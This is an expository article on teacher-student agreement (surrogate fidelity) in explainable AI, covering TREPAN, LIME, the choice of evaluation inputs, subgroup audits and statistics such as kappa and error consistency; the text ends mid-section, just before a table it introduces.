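# Teacher-Student Agreement as a Measure of Explainability

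## What a teacher, a student and an agreement rate are

Teacher-student agreement is a measure of how closely a simple, readable model reproduces the predictions of a complicated one. Researchers in explainable AI, which tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people, use it to judge one common kind of explanation. They take a model whose workings nobody can follow, such as a deep neural network, and train a much simpler model to copy its predictions. The complicated model is the teacher and the simple one is the student, which many papers call a surrogate. The agreement rate, which many papers call fidelity, is the share of inputs on which the two models make the same prediction. The practice goes back at least to the 1990s and now appears in official guidance. ICO's *Annexe 3*, from the UK's data-protection regulator, lists such students, "often a decision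 tree or rule list", among the ways to explain an opaque system.

### Classifiers and deep networks

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and returns one of a fixed set of labels. The description is a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income, age and debts, and the label might be "will repay" or "will default". A training procedure derives the rule connecting features to labels from past cases with known labels. It adjusts the numbers inside the program, called parameters, until the output matches the labels on most of those cases. Many classifiers first compute a probability for each label and then return the most probable one.

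A deep network does this in layers of small units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) says "We understand the math of the trained network exactly", but admits that nobody knows why those operations produce the behaviour. A network can have billions of parameters, and the effect of each one on the output depends on the others. It is also hard to label neurons with concepts, since a concept that the network uses may be spread across several of them. Recent work makes the problem look somewhat less hopeless. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons can describe a language model's computation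 about as sparsely as the special-purpose units that researchers had been training auxiliary networks to extract. That helps specialists who can inspect the network's internals, but it doesn't give a loan officer an explanation to read.

A model can also be opaque because it is secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for a person to understand or proprietary. Either kind can be the teacher, because training a student requires only the teacher's predictions.

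### What makes a model readable

*A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists three kinds of model that the literature recognises as readable: decision trees, rules and linear models. A decision tree is a flow chart in which each internal node tests a feature ("is income below 20,000?"), each branch is an answer, and each end point, or leaf, carries a label. A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements in which the first one that applies decides the label. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and a linear classifier compares the total with a threshold.

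A model's form alone does not make it readable. The strict test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is whether a person, given the input and the parameters, could work through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. A tree with ten tests passes. A tree with ten thousand nodes is harder to place, because the path for one case may be short even though nobody could take in the whole tree. A linear model with thousands of non-zero weights fails, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), even though anyone can inspect each weight. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) uses a separate term, decomposability, for models whose parts a person can study one at a time, such as a sum of curves with one curve per feature.

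A readable student has to be small, and its size limits how well it can imitate the teacher. Rudin argues that nobody needs the teacher for high-stakes decisions, since small models are readable from the start, and that on tabular data with meaningful features a readable model often predicts just as well. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, also separate models that are transparent by design from explanations added afterwards, and consider the explanations most useful where transparency by design is not feasible. Students are explanations added afterwards.

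### Accuracy and agreement

Write T(x) for the teacher's prediction on input x, S(x) for the student's, and y for the true label. On a set of n inputs:

- teacher's accuracy = the number of inputs with T(x) = y, divided by n
- student's accuracy = the number of inputs with S(x) = y, divided by n
- agreement rate = the number of inputs with S(x) = T(x), divided by n

The true label does not appear in the last line. Anyone who can query both models can therefore compute an agreement rate on cases whose outcome nobody knows yet, and the result carries no information about whether either model is right. Here are ten invented loan applicants:

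| Case | True outcome | Teacher | Student | Teacher right | Student right | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repaid | repaid | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | repaid | defaulted | defaulted | no | no | yes |
| 4 | repaid | repaid | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | defaulted | defaulted | repaid | yes | no | no |
| 6 | repaid | repaid | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
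| 7 | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | yes | yes | yes |
| 8 | defaulted | repaid | repaid | no | no | yes |
| 9 | repaid | repaid | repaid | yes | yes | yes |
| 10 | defaulted | defaulted | defaulted | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | | | | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The teacher is 80% accurate, the student is 70% accurate, and they agree on 90% of cases. The agreement rate is higher than both accuracies because the student repeats the teacher's two mistakes, in cases 3 and 8. With only two labels, the models agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the rate depends on how much their errors overlap. If the student had made its three mistakes on cases the teacher got right, the accuracies would be the same, but the agreement rate would be 50%.

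Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, argues that evaluators have to assess a student's fidelity and accuracy separately, because a student may faithfully reproduce its teacher's errors. Burger also ties fidelity to a stated evaluation distribution, the population of inputs from which the test cases come. A figure such as "90% agreement" is incomplete unless that distribution is stated.

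Before agreement is counted, the student learns from either the teacher's labels or its probabilities. Burger gives the example of two inputs to which the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99. Both inputs get the same label, so a student trained on labels gets no information about the teacher's uncertainty on the first.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents TREPAN, the classic algorithm for turning a network into a tree. An ordinary tree-learning program splits a fixed set of examples at every test, so it chooses the tests near the bottom of the tree using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage by using the trained network as an oracle, which can label as many new inputs as TREPAN needs.

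The algorithm discards the true labels and has the network relabel every training example. The tree starts as a single leaf, and the algorithm then repeats a cycle of steps.

It first picks a leaf to expand. For each candidate node n it estimates reach(n), the fraction of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity(n), the fraction of those arrivals on which the tree already matches the network. It then expands the node with the largest value of

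reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)).

TREPAN scores each leaf by the share of all inputs that reach it and get a different label from the network's. If 40% of inputs reach leaf A and the tree matches the network on 95% of them, A's score is 0.40 × 0.05 = 0.02. If 10% reach leaf B and the tree matches the network on 70% of them, B's score is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03, so TREPAN expands B first. The scores of all the leaves add up to one minus the agreement rate, so TREPAN always expands the leaf that contributes most to disagreement.

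Next, TREPAN generates artificial patients for that node and has the network label each one. These patients must satisfy every test on the path from the root, such as "age over 55" and "chest pain present". TREPAN picks their feature values at random, according to how often each value occurs in the training data. Because it models every feature separately, it can produce combinations that no real patient would show. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and artificial together, before choosing any test.

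A single test can combine several conditions. TREPAN uses m-of-n splits, which a case passes if at least m of the n listed conditions hold. For example, "at least 2 of: age over 60, high cholesterol, abnormal heart trace" replaces three separate two-condition rules. To find such a split, the algorithm starts with the single-feature test that best separates the network's labels, then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one.

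TREPAN keeps a node as a leaf once it is very likely that the network gives nearly all the cases reaching that node the same label. Craven and Shavlik required less than a 5% chance that the most common label covered under 95% of cases. They also capped the tree at 15 internal nodes. A user can lower the cap to get a smaller tree, but it will agree with the network less often.

They tested the method on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (468 examples); recognising protein-coding DNA (20,000 examples); and inferring US Congress members' party from their votes (435 members). For comparison, they trained two conventional tree learners, C4.5 and ID2-of-3, directly on the true labels. All figures come from test cases not used in training.

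| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN tree accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | TREPAN-network agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 85.7% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 92.4% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 95.9% |

In every row, the tree that learned from the network does better than the trees that learned from the data, and the difference is statistically significant on every problem except the promoter problem. This was the argument for using a teacher. TREPAN's trees were also compact, averaging 10 internal nodes on protein coding, compared with 155 for C4.5. Craven and Shavlik used size as a proxy for comprehensibility and did not test whether people understood the trees.

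The last column needs to be read alongside the others. On heart disease, the network is wrong about 15.5% of patients and the tree about 18.2%, yet they disagree on only 5.9%. Because the label is yes-or-no, both must be wrong on 13.9%, so the tree repeats about nine tenths of the network's mistakes. On promoters, the agreement rate is lower than either accuracy, and the same calculation puts the shared errors at under 4%. The networks were tiny by present standards, with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units.

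### Students for every input and students for one case

A TREPAN tree is a global student, which means it is a single model meant to imitate the teacher on any input. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) instead fits a new student around each case to be explained. A teacher too complicated for any small model to imitate everywhere may still behave simply near one input.

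LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text, and obtains the teacher's prediction for each. It then fits a linear model g to the teacher f by minimising the weighted sum of squared differences

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²,

where z runs over the altered copies and the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows. A cap on the number of features keeps g readable. The width σ decides how large the neighbourhood is, and the chapter *LIME* in Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* warns that there is no good way to choose it and that a different width can reverse an explanation.

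Molnar's worked example is a spam filter for YouTube comments. The filter gives the comment "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a spam probability of 0.99. In the altered copies shown, the probability stays at 0.99 whenever "channel!" is present and drops to 0.17 whenever it is missing, whatever happens to the other words. The student accordingly gives "channel!" a large weight and the other words it lists a weight of zero. (The teacher here is itself a decision tree, only one too deep for anybody to follow.)

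That student approximates the teacher only on one comment and its near variants. It may fail completely on the next comment, and Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity. A high global rate does not guarantee agreement on an individual case either. If a heart patient receives a TREPAN tree with 94.1% agreement, that patient may be among the 5.9% for whom the tree and the teacher disagree. Someone who receives an agreement rate with a decision therefore needs to know whether the rate comes from a local or a global student.

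### Three claims that a high rate may suggest

If a student agrees with its teacher on 95% of a well-chosen set of inputs, that rate measures only how well the student predicts the teacher's output. A reader may easily conclude that the student also gives the teacher's reasons or describes how the world works. This risk was present from the start. Craven and Shavlik reported how often the labels matched, but they wanted readable trees so that users could understand how a network arrives at its decisions and scientists could review relationships the network had learned from the data.

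A person can use the heart-disease tree to predict the network's output correctly for about 94 in 100 patients like those in the test set, without running the network.

A student can match a teacher's predictions without sharing its reasons. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history but does not use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so a student could match many of the predictions with a rule about race and give a false explanation of why the model flagged someone. Rudin thinks this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary risk tool used in US courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Outsiders cannot easily determine whether it does. Rudin also objects that a student with 90% agreement gives wrong explanations 10% of the time. If anything, that error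 rate is too low, because it assumes that the reasons match whenever the labels do. Few researchers have tried to check that assumption. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that propose ways to evaluate explanations, and found 34 that compare a student's outputs with the teacher's and 3 that compare how the two models justify them.

In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) gives a case in which copying a good model produced a poor description of the data. The models predicted medical insurance costs, which are amounts and not labels, so Eshbaugh measured fit by R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect score. A neural network scored 0.87 on the true costs, and a linear model trained on the same data scored 0.78. A linear student trained to imitate the network scored 0.92 against the network's outputs but only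 0.67 on the true costs, worse than the linear model trained directly on the data. This can happen because, in least-squares fitting, a line fitted to the network's outputs differs from a line fitted to the true costs by exactly the line that fits the network's errors. The student therefore reproduces whatever part of those errors is linear. The insurance figures come from one small data set and have no error bars, so the size of the gap deserves less weight than the mechanism.

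Even an accurate teacher can rely on patterns peculiar to its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. Their local students showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". In the training data, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A student that reports the importance of "Posting" describes this teacher correctly, but the word matters only because of a quirk in the message headers of this collection of posts.

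## Choosing the inputs on which agreement is counted

The agreement rate between two models depends on the inputs used to compare them, so it can change even when neither model does. Suppose a bank compares a student with its teacher on 10,000 recent loan applications. In 9,000 of them the applicant is clearly safe or clearly risky, and the models agree on 98%. The other 1,000 are borderline, and the models agree on only 60%. They therefore disagree on 180 clear cases and 400 borderline ones, for an overall agreement rate of 94.2%. Now suppose an ombudsman uses the same student to explain decisions that customers have appealed, and seven in ten appeals concern borderline cases. If the models agree as often as before on each kind of case, their agreement rate on appeals is 71.4%.

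The arithmetic is a weighted average. Divide the inputs into regions A₁, …, A_K that don't overlap and together cover everything. Then, as Burger writes it,

D = Σ μ(Aₖ) Dₖ,

where μ(Aₖ) is the share of the evaluation distribution that falls in region k and Dₖ is the disagreement inside that region. Disagreement can mean the share of inputs with different labels, as in the bank example, where D = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.058. Burger mostly uses the mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities, and the formula holds for that too. A region with a small share can have a terrible Dₖ and hardly move the total.

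The inputs used to train the student also form a population, called the fitting distribution, which need not match the evaluation distribution. Craven and Shavlik, for instance, fitted their trees partly on artificial patients but counted agreement on real ones. A large mismatch can greatly reduce agreement. In *Good Teachers Explain* (2024), Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues used a teacher that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of pictures of objects and animals. A student trained on the teacher's outputs for ImageNet photographs agreed with it on 78.8% of ImageNet test images. The same kind of student, trained on the teacher's outputs for an unrelated collection of scenes, agreed on 16.7%.

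### Training cases and fresh cases

A large enough decision tree can memorise the teacher's label for every training case, so agreement on those cases is weak evidence of agreement on new ones. Neural students also agree with their teachers more often on training data than on new data. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) studied students that could in principle copy the teacher exactly, because they had the same architecture. On handwritten digits, these students agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, a student trained with 50,000 additional synthetic images agreed with its teacher on 95% of the training images but on less than 80% of the test images.

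One of the two main explanations Stanton and colleagues considered was that the training images might not have determined the teacher's behaviour on other images, so several different students could fit the training images equally well. To test this, they made the training images more varied. With a teacher built from five networks, the best way of varying them reached 86% test agreement, only slightly more than the 84.5% from ordinary cropping and flipping.

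Agreement may also be low because the training procedure fails to find a copy of the teacher that exists. To test this, researchers used a smaller network and measured agreement on the training data itself. Agreement was about 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83.3% after 5,000. They then started some students from a mix of the teacher's parameters and random ones. A student that started at one quarter teacher remained a poor copy, while one that started at 37.5% teacher reached nearly 100% agreement. The researchers concluded that the training procedure was the root cause. A readable student is also limited by its small size.

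Agreement on the training set can rank students in the wrong order. Students trained on the most heavily altered images had the lowest training agreement, just 60% when the teacher was a single network with the same architecture. Yet they had higher test agreement than some students trained on milder alterations. Agreement rates are therefore better judged on held-out cases.

A held-out rate still needs a baseline. Stanton and colleagues also tested students of a different teacher, and these often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) repeated this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with over 4,000 models for images, audio and text. In one image task, students disagreed with their teacher on 15.1% of test images, compared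 with 15.3% for networks of the same design that had never learned from that teacher.

The students gained more when the teacher had trained on heavily altered images and so fitted its training data less exactly. Disagreement was then 13.6%, against 19.5% for the best control. Agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on images the teacher got wrong, far more than on images it got right. An evaluator who has the true labels can find such a difference by treating the teacher's correct and incorrect predictions as two regions in the weighted average.

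### Real and generated inputs

Generated inputs, such as TREPAN's artificial patients, may describe nothing that could exist. Burger tested this on US census records with five numerical features: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. For each of 250 people, Burger generated 5,000 variants by adding random noise from a bell curve to every feature. In 72.86% of the variants, at least one value was physically impossible, usually a negative capital gain or loss. (The data set records both as amounts that cannot fall below zero.)

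A generator that preserved the correlations between features did no better, with violations in 73.20% of its variants. For somebody with no capital gains or losses, independent noise makes each of the two values negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three quarters of the variants. Preserving correlations doesn't prevent this, because the bell curve still extends below zero. Drawing values from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations.

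Other generated inputs are possible but very unlike real cases. In a breast-cancer data set, the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger added noise to the two separately, a detector flagged 66.4% of the results as unlike the real data. Noise that preserved the correlation reduced this to 11.7%. The correlation-preserving generator largely solved this problem but failed on the census constraints, so an evaluator has to check for both impossible inputs and unrealistic ones.

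A student's agreement with its teacher on inputs describing people who could not exist does not show how well the two agree on real applicants. Burger allows that strange inputs may be useful for testing a model's robustness, but an explanation of how the model treats plausible applicants should not be scored on them.

### The whole population or one neighbourhood

Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off among a student's complexity, its fidelity and its coverage, the size of the region it is meant to describe. They trained a neural network to separate two interlocking half-moons of points, then drew circles of different sizes around one point. Inside each circle they fitted a student with a straight boundary. As the circle shrank, the student matched the network better, and its weight on the first feature changed from positive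 to negative. Molnar warns about this kind of reversal in his textbook. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend looking at a range of sizes.

Software defaults can be a poor guide to how wide a neighbourhood to use. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) measured the root-mean-square gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities inside neighbourhoods of several widths. For one teacher on a wine data set, LIME's gap was 0.009 at a width of 0.1, but 0.652 at LIME's default width, which is about 2.7 for this data set. A student that always output 0.5 would have done better than LIME at the default width, because its gap could not exceed 0.5.

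Much of that error comes from the fitting distribution. LIME draws its altered copies from the whole feature space. LEMON, another linear method, draws them directly from the neighbourhood. Its gap at the same width was 0.303.

Even in a sensible neighbourhood, average agreement can hide errors close to the case being explained. Burger's first experiment used the half-moons again, with a small neural network as teacher. Burger picked 50 points where the teacher's probability was almost even, between 0.49 and 0.51, and fitted a separate logistic student with a straight boundary around each. Burger trained each student on 3,000 randomly shifted copies of its point and scored it on 4,500 new ones.

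| Distance from the explained point | Share of scored inputs | Mean squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.1094 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.0838 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.0437 |
| Whole neighbourhood | 100% | 0.0536 |

Taking square roots, the typical gap between the two probabilities is about 0.33 near the explained point and 0.23 overall. The overall score is low because more than three quarters of the inputs lie far from the point, where the teacher is easier to imitate. All 50 points sit on the teacher's decision boundary, so the experiment shows what happens with borderline cases and may exaggerate the problem for clear ones. (Burger also scored the students against a simple reference predictor, and they again did worst near the point.)

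Good agreement near a case does not determine the explanation either. In Burger's third experiment, the teacher was a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) that used six features from the census data. For each of 250 people, Burger resampled 1,500 records from similar real people and fitted a linear student to the teacher's outputs on them. Burger then shuffled each feature column separately, which kept the values but broke the links between features, and fitted a second student.

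On the 50 most similar people outside the training data, the two students matched the teacher almost equally well, with mean squared disagreements of 0.00642 and 0.00656, but their most important features differed in 20.4% of cases. Some of that difference is sampling noise, since a fresh draw without shuffling changed the top feature in 8.0% of cases. LIME's own sampling method changed it in 90.0% of cases and also raised the mean squared disagreement to 0.01718. Measuring agreement can therefore expose a poor sampling method, but Burger could not have used it to decide which of the first two students to believe.

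### The teacher's labels or its probabilities

Scoring, like training, can use either the teacher's labels (also called hard labels) or its probabilities. Labels hide uncertainty here too. If the teacher gives an applicant a 0.51 chance of repaying and the student gives 0.95, their labels match. Comparing probabilities can hide a changed decision. If the teacher gives 0.51 and the student gives 0.49, the squared difference is only 0.0004, but the first prediction leads to approval of the loan and the second to refusal. Labels show which decisions the student gets wrong, while probabilities show how close each decision was. Reporting both takes little extra work.

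Training students on probabilities instead of labels made almost no difference in Burger's half-moon experiment. Near the explained points, disagreement was 0.1093 with probabilities and 0.1094 with labels, probably because a straight boundary cannot follow a curved one, however much information the student receives about it.

With many classes, the probabilities matter more, and so does their scaling. Stanton and colleagues divided the networks' raw scores by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so the student also learns from the classes the teacher ranks second and third. But at a very high temperature every class counts equally, and a small student may use its limited capacity on classes that never affect the decision. In their experiments, raising the temperature from 1 to 4 improved test agreement more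 than adding variety to the images did.

### Familiar and shifted data

Held-out cases usually come from the same source as the training data, so a high agreement rate on them may not hold when conditions change. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested this with pictures of birds. In the training pictures, waterbirds always appear on water and landbirds always on land, so a model can classify them by the bird or by the background. The teacher had been guided to use the bird. The researchers trained some students on its outputs in the usual way, and trained others to also match heat maps of the image areas the teacher used for each prediction. They then tested the students on pictures with the backgrounds swapped.

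| Student's training | Agreement, familiar backgrounds | Agreement, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 95.5% | 61.8% |
| With heat maps | 97.6% | 69.1% |
| Usual, five times longer | 97.5% | 69.2% |
| With heat maps, five times longer | 98.8% | 80.2% |

On familiar pictures, all four students appear to copy the teacher well, and only 3.3 percentage points separate the best from the worst. On swapped pictures, the gap is over 18 points, and the lowest agreement is 61.8%, not far above the 50% that random guessing would give with two labels. The student with the lowest agreement classified only 31.1% of the swapped pictures correctly, as one would expect if it mostly followed the background. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report that the teacher's own accuracy also fell, from 99.0% on familiar pictures to 61.2% on swapped ones.

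The same thing can happen when researchers simplify a model directly instead of training a new one. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, then compressed part of each model's internal calculations to as few as four dimensions. The compressed versions matched nearly 100% of the originals' predictions on familiar bracket patterns but diverged considerably on new ones, where the originals still got almost everything right. A different simplification instead made the model do slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

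Some shifts in the inputs barely affect the student's fit. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on California house prices, leaving out the homes in the lowest and highest tenths by income, and fitted a linear student to it. The student accounted for about 65% of the variation in the network's outputs on incomes within the training range and about the same in the highest tenth, but only 29% in the lowest. That drop may overstate how much worse the student is, because the same size of error gives a lower percentage if the network's outputs vary less among poorer homes. In the highest tenth, the student predicted actual prices better than the network did. The network had become unreliable there, but the student's fit to it did not reveal this. An evaluator who expects a particular change in the inputs has to test that change, because results on one kind of shifted data are weak evidence about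 another.

### Which inputs suit which purpose

To describe a model's routine behaviour, the evaluator should use recent real cases that the student has not trained on, in the proportions in which they arrive. A bank, for example, would take a random sample of last month's applications. The result holds as long as the mix of applicants stays roughly the same, so a new product or a recession is a reason to measure agreement again.

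An audit of a subgroup needs a separate agreement rate for that group, because the overall rate mainly reflects the largest groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested student models on data about incomes, bar exams, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. Agreement differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and for some disadvantaged groups it was as much as 21% below the average.

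The direction of the disagreements also matters. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the size of a student's error in the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions equals the difference between its average signed errors in the two groups. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on 10% of men and 10% of women, in every case approving men the teacher refused and refusing women the teacher approved. Agreement is 90% in both groups, yet the student shifts the gap in approval rates by 20 percentage points. An auditor relying on the student could then find discrimination in a fair teacher or miss it in an unfair one. The audit should therefore count the two directions of disagreement separately within each group.

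When the student is used to explain one decision, the first input to check is the case itself. If the student gives it a different label from the teacher, the student's rule explains a decision the teacher did not make. If the labels match, the evaluator can count agreement on similar real cases, or on generated ones that respect the known constraints, and state how far they are from the original case. Burger advises scoring the student at the case, close to it and across the whole neighbourhood, and repeating the explanation with different samples. If the most important feature changes between samples, the evaluator should tell the person who receives the explanation.

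## Computing the agreement rate and correcting it for accuracy

Once an evaluator has chosen the inputs, the agreement rate is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because two models that are usually right will agree on most cases even if neither learned from the other. On a yes-or-no task, a network and a tree that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of cases. The evaluator therefore has to work out what the rate would have been if the tree had not copied the network.

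### Matching labels

Write A for the raw agreement rate, the number of inputs with S(x) = T(x) divided by n. It comes from a sample, so it needs a confidence interval. Wilson's formula for a 95% interval works well for rates near 100%. With z = 1.96, the limits are

(A + z²/2n ± z√(A(1−A)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

Craven and Shavlik reported 94.1% agreement on heart disease, or 285 of 303 patients, which gives a Wilson interval of 90.8% to 96.2%. On protein coding they had 20,000 examples, so the interval around 92.4% is narrower, from 92.0% to 92.8%. The simpler textbook formula, A ± z√(A(1−A)/n), fails when the models never disagree. For 100 matches in 100 cases, it gives an interval of zero width, while Wilson's lower limit is 96.3%.

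The interval accounts only for the random sampling of cases. A student trained again on different data might agree with the teacher more or less often, and measuring that variation requires training several students.

### Rare labels

Suppose a bank's teacher model flags 30 of 1,000 payments as fraud, and the student flags 20:

| | Student flags | Student passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher flags | 10 | 20 | 30 |
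| Teacher passes | 10 | 960 | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The models agree on 970 payments, or 97.0%. But a student that passed every payment would also agree with the teacher on 97.0%, and it would explain nothing about fraud.

Agreement per label exposes the problem. For label k it is

Aₖ = 2 × (cases both models label k) / (cases the teacher labels k + cases the student labels k).

In the example, agreement is 2 × 10 / 50 = 40% on flags and 2 × 960 / 1,950 = 98.5% on passes. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, show that with two labels the raw rate is an average of these two figures, weighted by how often the models use each label, which here gives flags a weight of 2.5%. A customer whose payment the teacher has flagged may want a more direct figure, the share of the teacher's flagged payments that the student also flags, which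 is 10 of 30, or one in three.

Clinicians' readings of medical images can show the same pattern. In *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, average agreement was 0.97 on the absence of a finding and 0.25 on its presence.

A common remedy is Cohen's kappa, which compares A with E, the agreement expected from two raters who assign labels at random but keep their own label frequencies. The formula is kappa = (A − E)/(1 − E). For the fraud student, E = 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.951 and kappa is 0.39. For the student that passes everything, kappa is 0.

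Statisticians dispute this definition of chance. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains the main objection, which is that two raters may give most cases the same label because they correctly recognise that most cases deserve it, yet kappa treats that agreement as chance. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two raters agreed on 94.0% of 1,170 decisions. Their kappa was 0.71, but Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that defines chance differently, was 0.93. If evaluators publish the table of counts, readers can compute whichever coefficient they trust.

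### Agreement on probabilities

When both models output probabilities, the usual measure is the mean squared difference D = (1/n) Σ (g(x) − f(x))², where f is the teacher's probability and g the student's. Burger interprets D using the Brier loss, which is the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Suppose the teacher gives an applicant a 0.8 chance of repaying and the student gives 0.6. If the teacher's probability is correct, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, and the student's is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20. The difference, 0.04, equals the squared difference between 0.8 and 0.6. D is therefore the average extra loss expected from using the student instead of the teacher if the teacher's probabilities are correct.

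Stanton and colleagues also report the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL = (1/n) Σ Σₖ fₖ(x) log(fₖ(x)/gₖ(x)),

where k runs over the labels. It is zero when the probabilities are identical, and it punishes differences near 0 and 1 more heavily. If the teacher gives 0.99 and the student 0.90, the squared difference is 0.0081, the same as for 0.59 and 0.50. The divergence is 0.071 for the first pair and 0.016 for the second. Decision-tree students can break this measure. A leaf whose training cases all had the same label often outputs a probability of exactly 0 for the others, and the divergence is then infinite if the teacher considers any of them possible.

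Some evaluators compare log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), instead. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model built students of 32 clinical models by querying them. The average gap in log-odds was 0.126, compared with 0.186 for students built by an analyst. A gap of 0.126 means the odds differ by about 13%, or about three percentage points for a patient at 50% risk and about a tenth of a point for one at 1%. The language model's students matched more closely but were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. Agreement is hard to compare between students of different sizes, so evaluators should report size alongside agreement.

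For a teacher that predicts amounts, Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, divide each gap between the teacher's and student's predictions by the larger of the two, then subtract the average from 1. The score depends on where the scale starts. Predictions of 20 °C and 10 °C score 0.50, but the same temperatures in kelvin score 0.97. R², the share of variation accounted for, stays the same when the scale's starting point changes.

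### What accuracy alone forces

Take a yes-or-no task on which the teacher has accuracy a and the student accuracy b, and let w be the share of cases that both get right. The share that both get wrong is then 1 − a − b + w. With two labels, the models agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = w + (1 − a − b + w) = 1 − a − b + 2w.

Only w can vary once the accuracies are known. It can't exceed the smaller of a and b, which gives A its maximum of 1 − |a − b|. It also can't fall below a + b − 1, because two groups that together exceed the whole must overlap, and this gives a minimum of a + b − 1. (If a + b is less than 1, w can be zero and the minimum is 1 − a − b.) If the errors are independent, w = ab and

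E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

For the ten loan applicants invented earlier, agreement had to be between 50% and 90%, and independent errors would have given 62%. The student agreed with the teacher on 90% of the applicants, the maximum possible.

With more than two labels, the maximum agreement rate is the same as with two, but the minimum changes because the models can both be wrong and still disagree. The minimum is then a + b − 1 or zero, whichever is larger.

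### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this into a score by putting E into the formula for kappa:

error consistency = (A − E)/(1 − E).

With more than two labels, A has to be the share of cases that both models get right or both get wrong. The score is 1 if the models err on exactly the same cases, 0 if their errors overlap only as much as independent errors would, and negative if they overlap less. It is easiest to interpret in terms of disagreement, as 1 − (observed disagreement)/(expected disagreement).

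Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer an interpretation for models of equal accuracy. If a student copies the teacher's answer on a share c of cases and answers independently on the rest, its agreement is c + (1 − c)E. Substituting that into the error consistency formula gives exactly c, so a student that copied half its answers would have an error consistency of 0.5.

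For TREPAN on heart disease, E = 0.845 × 0.818 + 0.155 × 0.182 = 0.719, so error consistency is (0.941 − 0.719)/(1 − 0.719) = 0.79. The same calculation for all four data sets gives:

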